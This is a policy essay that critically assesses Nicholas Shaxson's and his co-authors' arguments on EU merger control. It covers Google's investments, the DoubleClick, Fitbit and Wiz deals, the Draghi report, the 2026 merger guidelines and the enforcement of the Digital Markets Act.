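Google for Startups, the company's support programme for new firms, accounted for 57.8% of Google's investments between 2015 and 2024. Many of the firms it helps give Google no shares. If the programme made up the same share of Google's full total, removing it would leave about 2,500 investments, close to Microsoft's figure, which includes Microsoft's own start-up programme. Google's count also covers its charitable arm, Google.org, and a fund for digital news, so a grant to a newspaper may count as much as a stake in a software company.

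The paper explains all this, but Shaxson and Rock leave it out of a summary for Harvard's Carr-Ryan Center. They describe the investments there as minority stakes and say that Google has over 6,000 companies in its "direct orbit". They compare Google to the owner of a long cartoon arm that reaches into these companies and flicks switches so that they send Google more data. The paper says only that Google's support can lead to partnerships such as data sharing, and it doesn't measure how often this happens.

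It is also unclear whether 5,899 is the number of companies. Blankertz and colleagues write of investments "into different companies", but their table counts records of deals. A start-up that raised money from Google in three rounds could therefore appear three times, and they don't say whether they removed repeats.

Google is a large investor in the ordinary sense. Bloomberg, which mostly covers bigger deals, ranked Google's venture-capital arm, GV, eighth in the world by number of deals in the first half of 2025. No other technology company made the top ten. But GV's 46 deals in those six months are far fewer than the 608 investments PitchBook recorded for Google in all of 2024.

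A company can influence a start-up without owning shares in it. Running an accelerator lets it see new technology early and shape a start-up's plans. Google also gives start-ups free credits for its cloud, and a firm that builds its product there may find it expensive to move. PitchBook's data omit firms that received only credits, so Blankertz and colleagues call their count a lower bound on the start-ups that depend directly on Google's support. The count may well be a lower bound on the firms Google has helped, but they haven't shown that those firms depend on Google.

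To measure Google's control, a researcher would need to know the size of each stake, its voting rights and any board seats, vetoes or exclusive terms. For firms in which Google holds no shares, the researcher would need to know how much of their computing they buy from Google, what it would cost to leave and what data they share. Comparing start-ups that narrowly won a place in Google's accelerator with those that narrowly missed one could show whether the winners became less likely to compete with Google. Little of this information is public. Blankertz and colleagues propose that the Commission systematically review Google's investments and agreements whenever it assesses the company's market power, which could provide the data.

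The shift from buying companies to backing them is also less clear than the totals suggest. Accepting a start-up into an accelerator is hardly a substitute for buying it, and Apple and Meta also bought fewer companies but did not invest in many more. The study acknowledges that closer antitrust scrutiny may have discouraged acquisitions and that a growing industry has more start-ups looking for money.

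### The "more economic approach" and DoubleClick

Competition authorities judge mergers using industrial organisation (IO) economics, which models firms and markets. Blankertz and colleagues trace its rise in Europe to 2001, when the Commission blocked General Electric's purchase of Honeywell, which the American authorities had approved. American critics said the Commission lacked economic expertise. Reforms in 2004 brought a "more economic approach" to EU merger control, along with a chief economist. Blankertz and colleagues say officials have since worried mainly about horizontal mergers, which join direct competitors, and have dismissed the dangers of vertical mergers, which join firms at different stages of a supply chain. The authors use "vertical" loosely, to include mergers between sellers of related products.

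DoubleClick is their main example. Websites used its ad server, a program that chooses which advertisement fills each space on a page. DoubleClick was also setting up an exchange where advertisers could bid for those spaces. Google, already dominant in search advertising, agreed in April 2007 to buy the company for $3.1 billion. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of America's two antitrust authorities, approved the deal that December, and the European Commission did so in March 2008.

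Critics had warned that Google might bundle its products. A company with power over product A, such as search advertising, could sell it only together with product B, such as ad serving, and so drive out B's other suppliers. FTC economists wrote in 2008 that this is profitable only under stringent conditions:

1. The company has substantial market power over A.
2. It can commit itself to the bundle, for example by integrating the two technologies so closely that separating them would be very costly.
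3. B has large economies of scale, so rivals that lose customers to the bundle face much higher unit costs and may leave the market.
4. A and B are not strong complements, meaning products that customers need together.
5. The suppliers of B cannot easily start selling A.

The condition about complements comes from the Chicago School, the group of economists and lawyers to which Robert Bork belonged. Suppose a monopolist sells A, which costs nothing to supply, and competing firms sell B for the $10 it costs them. Customers need one unit of each and will pay $100 for the pair, so the monopolist can charge $90 for A. If it took over B and sold the pair for $100, it would spend $10 supplying B and still earn $90. There is only one monopoly profit to take, so the monopolist gains nothing by driving out B's suppliers.

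Blankertz and colleagues object that an authority has to establish all five of these conditions. If it were 80% sure of each, and the five were independent, it would be only 33% sure of them all (0.8⁵). That low figure would be correct if harm required all five, because harm would then be unlikely. But the list describes one way of doing harm, and a merged company may have others.

In their account, the Commission applied the same test to the deal. It decided that Google and DoubleClick were not competitors and that Google lacked the market power to foreclose rivals in online advertising as a whole. It also thought that bundling would cause Google large losses in its main business in return for "limited gains from revenues in ad serving".

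### What Google did with DoubleClick

In September 2025 the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion for favouring its own advertising services. PPC Land's *European Commission imposes €2.95 billion fine on Google for ad tech abuse* dates the conduct from 2014 to 2025. It involved both the ad server and the ad exchange that Google had bought, by then called DoubleClick for Publishers and AdX. According to the law firm McDermott Will & Emery, the Commission found that the ad server gave AdX advance information about the best bid from competing exchanges. If that bid was $2.00, AdX could win the space with $2.01 when it might otherwise have had to offer $2.50, and the website would lose the difference. Google's buying tool for advertisers also placed its bids mostly on AdX. Tamsut (2025), in *European Commission fines Google in ad-tech antitrust case*, reported that Google called the fine unjustified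 and said it would appeal.

In 2008 the Commission misjudged how Google could profit from buying DoubleClick. It weighed losses in search advertising against extra revenue from ad serving, but the ad server was valuable because it ran the selection and could steer sales to Google's exchange. The FTC came closer, considering whether Google might use DoubleClick's ad server to benefit its own service for placing advertisements on websites, but it dismissed the danger. *European Commission Clears Google/DoubleClick* (2008), a note by RBB, the consultancy that advised Google, records that the Commission also examined a wide range of non-horizontal theories of harm. The claim that IO economics kept officials from seeing vertical concerns is therefore too strong. They considered those concerns but made a bad prediction, which still counts seriously against their methods.

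### Should the authorities have blocked it?

Blankertz and colleagues call the Commission's predictions "demonstrably false" from today's perspective. That is fair about the Commission's view of Google's incentives, but abuse that began in 2014 doesn't prove that Google already had the power to foreclose rivals in 2008. In Fortune's *Privacy concerns dog Google DoubleClick deal* (2007), an analyst said Google had a "very, very small share" of display advertising. Microsoft had just agreed to pay $6 billion for another advertising firm, aQuantive, and looked like a strong rival, though it later wrote off nearly all of that money.

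Later abuse also does not by itself show that a merger was unlawful. In April 2025 the American judge Leonie Brinkema ruled that Google had illegally tied its ad server to its exchange and monopolised both markets. She did not find that Google's purchase of DoubleClick was anticompetitive, as ITIF's *Ad Tech Decision Against Google Rests on Shaky Legal Reasoning* (2025) points out. ITIF, a technology think tank, is hostile to the rest of her ruling.

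It is hard to know what would have happened without the deal. According to the Justice Department, as reported in Tech Policy Press' *How Three Mergers Buttressed Google's Ad Tech Monopoly, Per DOJ*, Google had built its own ad server and failed to win customers for it, while the merged firm had 60% of the market. This suggests that the purchase mattered a great deal. But Google was giving away tools that DoubleClick charged for, and a former DoubleClick executive recalls in Deccan Herald's *This deal helped turn Google into an ad powerhouse* that "we were terrified". Google might have won anyway, more slowly. William Kovacic, who voted for the deal as an FTC commissioner, says in the same article that he would have voted to challenge it if he had known what he knew by 2020, and that a challenge would have been "difficult but not impossible".

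The deal is hard to undo now, and that is a better argument for stricter merger control than the fine is. In September 2026 Brinkema refused to make Google sell AdX, calling a sale "neither realistic nor needed", according to TechSpot's *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law*. She chose behavioural remedies, which are promises or orders about conduct. Google had argued that its exchange handles 55 million requests a second and has to keep working, according to ABC News' *Judge orders changes to Google's digital ads business* (2026). This would not have been a problem in 2007, when the exchange was still new. Blankertz and colleagues want Google to sell parts of the business. The Commission's preliminary view is also that only a sale would end the conflicts of interest, according to Constantin's *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange* (2026).

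### Fitbit

Google's $2.1 billion purchase of Fitbit, which makes fitness trackers, is a weaker example. The Commission took the vertical risks seriously this time and approved the deal in December 2020 only after Google made three commitments:

- For at least ten years, Google would store Fitbit's health and fitness data separately and not use them for advertising.
- For ten years, other digital health companies would keep their access to Fitbit users' data through its web interface.
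- Google would not charge other makers of wearable devices for the core functions that connect their products to Android phones, or selectively make those functions worse.

Blankertz and colleagues argue that these commitments addressed the wrong danger, because Google let Fitbit decline. They don't report that Google broke any of the commitments, but none required it to keep Fitbit competitive. Fitbit's annual sales fell from 10.8 million devices in 2020 to 6.6 million in 2023, and its revenue fell from $1.13 billion in 2020 to $0.91 billion in 2024. Monthly users fell by only 4% by 2023. Google launched its own Pixel Watch in 2022 and closed Fitbit's web dashboard in 2024.

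The authors admit that they can't explain why Google bought Fitbit without meaning to develop it. They suggest that Google may have wanted income from licensing its watch software to Samsung, or feared that Apple would buy Fitbit. They also suggest that it may have been a killer acquisition, a possibility that BEUC, a European consumer organisation, had asked the Commission to consider in 2020. But Fitbit's decline could also have come from bad management or competition with Apple, and the authors don't compare Fitbit with other makers of trackers or with its own record before the sale.

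The 2025 study also gives two views of killer acquisitions. It expresses surprise that the Commission seems not to have considered the idea, but elsewhere dismisses it as a new label that IO economists gave an old problem. If the idea does explain Google's purchase of Fitbit, the Commission used too little of the available economics, which is different from using the wrong kind.

### IO economics and the Chicago School

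Blankertz and colleagues use "IO economics" and "Chicago School antitrust economics" interchangeably, because they think IO as authorities practise it reflects Chicago ideas. This is wrong as a description of the whole field. The pure Chicago argument is that a monopolist gains nothing from bundling. The FTC's list of circumstances in which it does gain follows later work by economists such as Michael Whinston, who showed in 1990 that a monopolist can profit by tying two products together to drive out a rival that needs scale.

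Enforcers also use industrial organization (IO) economics. Brattle, an economic consultancy, provided analyses for the Justice Department in the advertising case that Google lost. Tommaso Valletti, the European Commission's chief competition economist from 2016 to 2019, became a prominent critic of European enforcement. Shaxson interviewed him for an early edition of the Balanced Economy Project's newsletter.

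The study is more persuasive about how companies use economics in a merger review. Google could pay for specialists. RBB defended the DoubleClick deal with an analogy to mergers in zinc, copper and brass, which leaves out nearly everything that made the advertising market unusual. Companies can also "spam the regulator" with long, technical submissions that officials have to answer. When the authority has to prove harm, every plausible objection helps the company, whichever school of economics it comes from. Shaxson and Godfrey earlier proposed making companies prove that a merger benefits society, which would address this problem more directly than changing the economic method.

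### Accounting and financial analysis

The alternative that Blankertz and colleagues recommend is accounting and financial analysis (AFA). They give it only a few lines in the Google paper, but Shaxson and three co-authors explain it in their ProMarket article on excessive prices. Blankertz, Davies and colleagues start from the audited accounts that companies already publish. An authority can compare a firm's return on capital, r, with k, the return that investors require for the risk. If the firm uses capital K, then

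$$\text{excess profit} = (r - k) \times K$$

A firm with $1 billion of capital, a return of 30% and a required return of 10% makes an excess profit of $200 million a year. One year of excess profit may be luck, but many in a row, with profits well above those of similar firms, suggest market power. This test works for a company like Meta, whose main products are free to users and so have no price to examine. It also improves on the markups in *Taken, not earned*, because profit is calculated after deducting research and head-office costs.

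British authorities have used the method for years. Oxera cites an inquiry into local buses that used it to estimate a cost to passengers of at least £72 million a year. The European Commission has used it occasionally, as in the case of Aspen, a drug company whose prices for cancer medicines exceeded its costs by almost 300% on average. But Blankertz, Davies and colleagues count only ten decisions on excessive prices since 2000, and the only one with a conclusive finding led to a fine of €1,000.

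Accounts can mislead too. Suppose a company spends $100 million on developing a program and $20 million on offices, and then earns $30 million a year. Accountants often treat the development as a running cost and leave it out of capital, so the return appears to be 150%. With the development included, it is 25%. *The Challenges of Using Return on Capital*, by four consultants at Analysis Group, adds that many companies in apparently competitive industries earn high excess returns. An authority can correct for some of this, but the corrections require judgement, and companies would hire experts to dispute them, as they do now.

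Mergers pose a further problem because accounts record the past, while a merger review has to predict the future. Blankertz and colleagues don't rerun either of their cases with AFA to show that it would have given a better answer. Price is one possible signal, since a buyer that expects monopoly profits should pay more, but it would not have singled out Google in the DoubleClick auction, where Microsoft and Yahoo made final bids of similar value. Officials would probably have learned more from Google's internal plans and from the warnings of websites and advertisers, although some of the loudest warnings came from Microsoft and Yahoo, which had just lost the auction.

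The Balanced Economy Project's *From Industrial Organisation Economics to Financial Analysis* calls AFA "complementary" to IO, and the ProMarket article calls it an "alternative or complement". The Google paper goes further and says authorities should reject Chicago School reasoning whenever they assess a deal by Google. The milder position is easier to defend. AFA can show that a company already earns monopoly profits, which would be a reason to distrust its next acquisition, but authorities would still have to work out what that acquisition would change.

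### What AI adds

Blankertz and colleagues base their warning about AI and vertical integration on the advantage that size and "deep pockets" give a company. Their evidence is a podcast in which the investor Keith Rabois says that Apple missed the AI wave but is still worth trillions of dollars because it is vertically integrated. If he is right, integration protects a company's existing business even when it falls behind in AI. That may be a reason to worry about Apple's hold on phones, but it doesn't show that integration lets a company take over AI.

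Google is a better example than Apple, since it owns a leading AI developer, a cloud business and many of the products through which people would use AI. The authors also cite research by Cecilia Rikap, who found that Google invested in more AI start-ups than Amazon or Microsoft did. They don't say how many of their own 5,899 records involve AI companies, or how large Google's stakes in them are.

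## European "competitiveness" and the Wiz decision, 2024 to 2026

While Shaxson and his co-authors were calling for stricter merger control, European leaders were debating whether to relax it. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, had asked Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and head of the European Central Bank, to report on Europe's competitiveness. He published his report on 9 September 2024, and its ideas on mergers influenced the guidelines the Commission adopted two years later.

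### Draghi's case for scale

Draghi argued that in some industries European companies are too small to bear the large fixed costs of competing worldwide. He gave the aircraft maker Airbus as an example of useful scale. He also thought the Commission relied too much on existing market shares in industries where future competition and innovation matter more. He proposed an "innovation defence", which would let companies justify a merger by showing that it would make them more able and more willing to innovate.

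To use the defence, companies would have to prove that they needed the merger and that it would not harm consumers in the long run. They would also have to commit to a level of investment that the Commission could check afterwards. Companies that were already dominant could not use the defence to grow further. Shaxson and Godfrey also wanted merging companies to carry the burden of proof, but for every merger, whereas Draghi would give companies an extra route to approval. The investment promise is weaker than it looks, because a company can spend the money badly and nobody can observe what the two firms would have spent as rivals.

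Draghi wanted a separate body to assess security and resilience in industries such as defence and energy, so that the Commission could weigh both in merger decisions. He also proposed a tool for investigating whole markets where ordinary antitrust enforcement is not enough, for example because companies keep prices high without an explicit agreement.

Think tanks disagreed about the result. Bruegel's *The Draghi report and competition policy* (2024) describes the competition chapter as a boost to robust enforcement. The Centre for European Reform's *Draghi and Letta’s proposals to reform competition policy* is more critical, arguing that looser rules would probably affect the markets that need them least. Its main example is telecoms, where innovation depends on slow-moving international standards.

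### The anti-monopoly reply

The Balanced Economy Project objected before Draghi had finished his report. In May 2024 it signed The Good Lobby's *Open letter to Mario Draghi and Ursula von der Leyen*, which called for the disclosure of all meetings with interest groups and for "economic balance and diversity, not monopoly". It made a fuller case in *European leaders risk increasing inequalities by turbo-charging failed “competitiveness” models*, a briefing written with LobbyControl and Rebalance Now and dated 4 September 2024, five days before Draghi's report. The briefing therefore responds to his speeches and does not address the conditions he attached to the innovation defence.

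Shaxson was still at the organisation in May and probably in September. Balanced Economy Project's *Update from Nicholas Shaxson*, which announces that he is stepping back, is undated, but its place among the organisation's posts suggests autumn 2024. The briefing has no named author. Its main argument resembles one in *The Finance Curse*, but that doesn't show that Shaxson wrote it. He seems to have written little about Draghi's report under his own name.

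The argument is that talk of "competitiveness" confuses competition between companies with competition between countries. Companies benefit from this confusion when they ask for subsidies, low taxes or permission to merge so that they can compete abroad. Other Europeans pay for these favours through taxes or higher prices, so Europe as a whole may lose even when the company gains. Balanced Economy Project, LobbyControl and Rebalance Now compare European champions to King Kongs unleashed on foreign Godzillas. They would rather split off the American giants' cloud businesses than build a European cloud giant.

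The three groups' most detailed example is telecoms. Europe has at least 34 mobile operators, while the United States has three and China four, and Draghi had urged governments to "support, not hamper, consolidation". The groups reply with research that found American prices to be seven times higher than Italian ones. Neither comparison settles whether governments should support consolidation. A customer in Lisbon can't choose a Finnish network, so the European total doesn't show how many operators a customer can choose from, and prices depend on wages, distances and data use as well as on mergers. It matters more whether the merging operators serve the same country. A merger between two French operators leaves French customers with one fewer option. Customers lose no options when a French operator merges with a Polish one, but the companies save less because each country still needs its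 own masts.

The groups also think the alarm about Europe's economy is exaggerated. They attribute most of America's recent lead in productivity growth to exchange rates and to Europeans' choice to work fewer hours. But they accept that American firms are far larger than European ones in key areas and that Europe risks becoming dangerously dependent on them. Smaller European suppliers would have to overcome that dependence with less money to spend than the American companies. The briefing offers only general ideas about how, such as public investment and support for small firms.

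### The new merger guidelines

The Commission published draft merger guidelines on 30 April 2026. The Dutch law firm De Brauw (2026) traces them to von der Leyen's political programme and Draghi's competition chapter. The Commission said in *Commission opens consultation on draft of new Merger Guidelines* that growing to the size global markets require can favour innovation, investment and resilience. Cleary Gottlieb's *New Draft EC Merger Guidelines* describes the Commission as more open to evidence of a merger's benefits, but also readier to challenge deals that entrench a dominant company.

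Stöhr and Budzinski warned in *Merger Control Meets Industrial Policy With the New EU Merger Guidelines* that mixing competition law with industrial and security policy could protect incumbents and let businesses capture the process. The competition authorities of seven countries, including Austria, Ireland and the Netherlands, had similar worries. In a statement summarised in MLex's *EU draft merger guidelines should preserve strong competition, authorities say* (2026), they supported the draft and were willing to consider resilience and sustainability, but warned against relaxing the rules to favour scale.

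The Commission adopted the final guidelines on 7 December 2026, and they apply to mergers notified from 1 January 2027. The Brussels Times' *New EU merger rules target “killer acquisitions” and market power threats* (2026) reports that the guidelines include the Commission's first guidance on killer acquisitions and an "Innovation Shield" for mergers it considers unproblematic. Von der Leyen said the Commission was creating the conditions for European companies to become world champions, according to El Español's *Bruselas relaja el control de fusiones para crear 'campeones europeos'* (2026). Teresa Ribera, the competition commissioner, warned that the reform was not a "blank cheque" for monopolies.

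The Commission already approved almost all mergers, so the new guidelines can't raise the approval rate much. They may matter more for deals that companies would once have thought hopeless, such as the merger of the train makers Siemens and Alstom, which the Commission blocked in 2019.

The guidelines also don't change which deals the Commission sees, so guidance on killer acquisitions can't help with deals that never reach it. Digital Merger Watch's *DMWs Contribution to Merger Guidelines Review Public Consultation* (2025) counts at least 191 acquisitions by Big Tech between 2019 and 2025, of which the Commission investigated eight. Draghi had pointed to a simple improvement, which is to make companies notify any deal above a certain price, as Germany and Austria do. That would require changing the law itself.

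### Excessive prices

In October 2025 Shaxson turned to companies that already have market power. In their ProMarket article, Blankertz, Davies and colleagues argue that the Commission could act against excessive prices without a new law. Article 102 of the EU treaty bans the abuse of a dominant position, and its first example, in Article 102(a), is "directly or indirectly imposing unfair purchase or selling prices".

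The Commission has mostly used Article 102 against exclusion, in which a dominant company keeps rivals out, and rarely against exploitation, in which the company overcharges customers or underpays suppliers. Blankertz, Davies and colleagues attribute this partly to a lack of guidelines on exploitation. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102* (2026), issued in September, cover only exclusionary conduct, so guidelines on exploitation are still lacking.

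They also blame IO economics, but they overstate their case when they write that it treats the price a monopolist charges as the fair one. They also describe how IO economists compare the price with marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit. Economists make that comparison to see when a price is above the competitive level.

The article recommends other comparisons alongside profit analysis. An authority can follow a price over time, as the CMA did before it fined Pfizer and Flynn £69 million over drug price rises of more than 2,300%. It can also compare prices across countries. The Commission found that Gazprom's contract prices for gas were persistently higher in some European countries than elsewhere. For start-ups that don't yet make a profit, the article suggests looking at market value, which reflects the profits that investors expect. This is weaker evidence of monopoly, since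 investors may also expect high profits from a better product.

An authority that finds a price excessive must then decide what price would be acceptable and keep checking it. In the Standard & Poor's and Aspen cases, the Commission accepted binding commitments to lower prices. Such commitments can help customers quickly, but they leave the company's power in place, which is Shaxson and Godfrey's own objection to conduct rules. They are also easier to supervise for a cancer drug than for an online platform that keeps changing what it sells.

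### Google's purchase of Wiz

Google announced in March 2025 that it would buy Wiz, an Israeli-American cloud security firm founded in 2020, for $32 billion. It was Google's largest acquisition. Most large businesses use several clouds, and Wiz's software scans all of them for weaknesses, including Amazon's and Microsoft's. Blankertz and colleagues begin *Google's hidden empire* with this deal and observe that security software has to be somewhat invasive to work.

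Shaxson's objection is clearest in an article he wrote with Rock for the Carr-Ryan Center. They argue that Wiz could supply Google with especially valuable corporate data from its rivals' clouds as well as its own. The American Justice Department had already cleared the deal, but Shaxson and Rock called on the European Commission to block it, partly because they believe the American government uses Big Tech as an arm of state power. They predicted that the Commission would probably not block the deal, and it did not.

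The Balanced Economy Project, which Shaxson had left by then, put more weight on neutrality. Open Markets Institute's *Open Markets Urges European Commission to Investigate Google’s Wiz Acquisition* summarises a submission that the Project made with the institute, ARTICLE 19 and the Dutch research group SOMO. Unlike an independent Wiz, Google has its own cloud to promote, so it might make Wiz work less well on other clouds to win their customers. The Project asked for a Phase II investigation, the in-depth stage of a merger review.

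Whether this strategy would pay depends on how customers respond. Suppose Google earns w a year from a Wiz customer on a rival cloud, and would earn an extra g if that customer moved its computing to Google. If Google made Wiz worse on rival clouds, a share s of these customers would drop Wiz and a share m would move to Google. Google would gain if

$$m \times g > s \times w$$

If the computing were worth ten times as much as the security subscription, Google would need more than one customer to move to its cloud for every ten that dropped Wiz in order to gain. But changing clouds is expensive, while changing security software may be much easier, so good alternatives to Wiz would make the strategy risky.

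In February 2026 the Commission cleared the deal without conditions after Phase I. According to The Brussels Times' *EU clears $32b Google-Wiz merger, saying rivals not threatened*, its investigation focused on cloud security and found no competition concerns. ITPro's *European Commission clears Google’s Wiz acquisition, citing 'credible competition'* reports that the main reason was that Google would still face "several credible competitors", including Amazon and Microsoft.

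The Balanced Economy Project and its allies called this a "serious error". In their joint statement, the Open Markets Institute's *European Civil Society Organisations Condemn Clearance of Google's Acquisition of Wiz*, they object that market shares and prices don't capture what customers lose when a cloud giant buys an independent security firm. Their best argument is that competition from Amazon and Microsoft does little for smaller cloud providers. Amazon and Microsoft can afford to develop their own security products, but a small European provider may depend on an outside supplier to offer its customers similar protection.

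An independent assessment, MediaLaws' *EU clearance of Google/Wiz*, finds it plausible that the deal did not warrant prohibition but is less sure that the Commission should have cleared it in Phase I. The assessment could not establish how the Commission had dealt with the campaigners' concerns, because the full decision was not available.

The claim about neutrality will be the easiest to check, because customers can see whether new Wiz features reach Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds later than Google's, or cost more there. The claim about data is harder to check, because an outsider would need Wiz's contracts and records of who viewed which data. The Commission made Google keep health data separate from advertising when it bought Fitbit, but imposed no such condition on the Wiz deal. A few years of good behaviour would not settle either question, since the advertising abuses for which the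 Commission fined Google began six years after it approved the DoubleClick deal.

### Fines, remedies and the Digital Markets Act

After the Commission clears a merger, it can still restrain the company through antitrust cases and the Digital Markets Act (DMA), a 2022 EU law that sets rules of conduct for the largest digital platforms. The Balanced Economy Project has signed several letters demanding tougher use of both. All of them were written after Shaxson left, so they show the organisation's position and not necessarily his.

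After the Commission fined Google over its advertising business in September 2025, the Balanced Economy Project and more than 70 other signatories wrote to von der Leyen and Ribera, urging them to make Google sell its advertising technology. They quoted Ribera's statement that a structural remedy was the "only way" to end Google's conflict of interest effectively, and argued that behavioural remedies had failed in earlier cases about Google's shopping service and Android. Their complaint that Europe has lost 30% of its media jobs since Google bought DoubleClick is less persuasive, because readers and classified advertising were moving online in the same years.

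Since an American judge has refused to order a sale, the Commission would now have to go further against an American company than the American court did.

The DMA was supposed to be faster. In April 2025 the Commission issued its first non-compliance decisions under the law, fining Apple and Meta, as Setari and Siragusa describe. A month earlier it had told Alphabet that Google's search engine did not comply with the ban on favouring its own services. The law sets an indicative deadline of 12 months for such investigations, but this one had been open for about two years when the Balanced Economy Project and over 30 other groups wrote to von der Leyen in 2026. According to Balanced Economy Project's *BEP Joins Coalition Urging EU to Enforce Digital Markets Act Penalties*, they were responding to a report that she had personally intervened to postpone a fine. The delay is documented, but her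 role rests on press reports, which Open Markets Institute's *Over 30 Civil Society Orgs Express ‘Grave Concern’* describes as credible.

Doubts about the Commission's resolve go back to at least January 2025, when a newspaper reported that the Commission was reassessing its DMA investigations into Apple, Meta and Google (Kirkwood, 2026, *Reviewing European Antitrust Activity in 2025*). The Centre for European Reform had already warned that Donald Trump might retaliate if Europe constrained American companies while helping its own. In February 2026 the Balanced Economy Project signed the Norwegian Consumer Council's *Letter to EU Institutions* (2026), in which 29 organisations opposed a Commission plan to loosen digital rules and asked the Commission to enforce the existing ones.

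The delay over Alphabet supports Shaxson and Godfrey's preference for break-ups over conduct rules, though a break-up would also need a Commission willing to order one.
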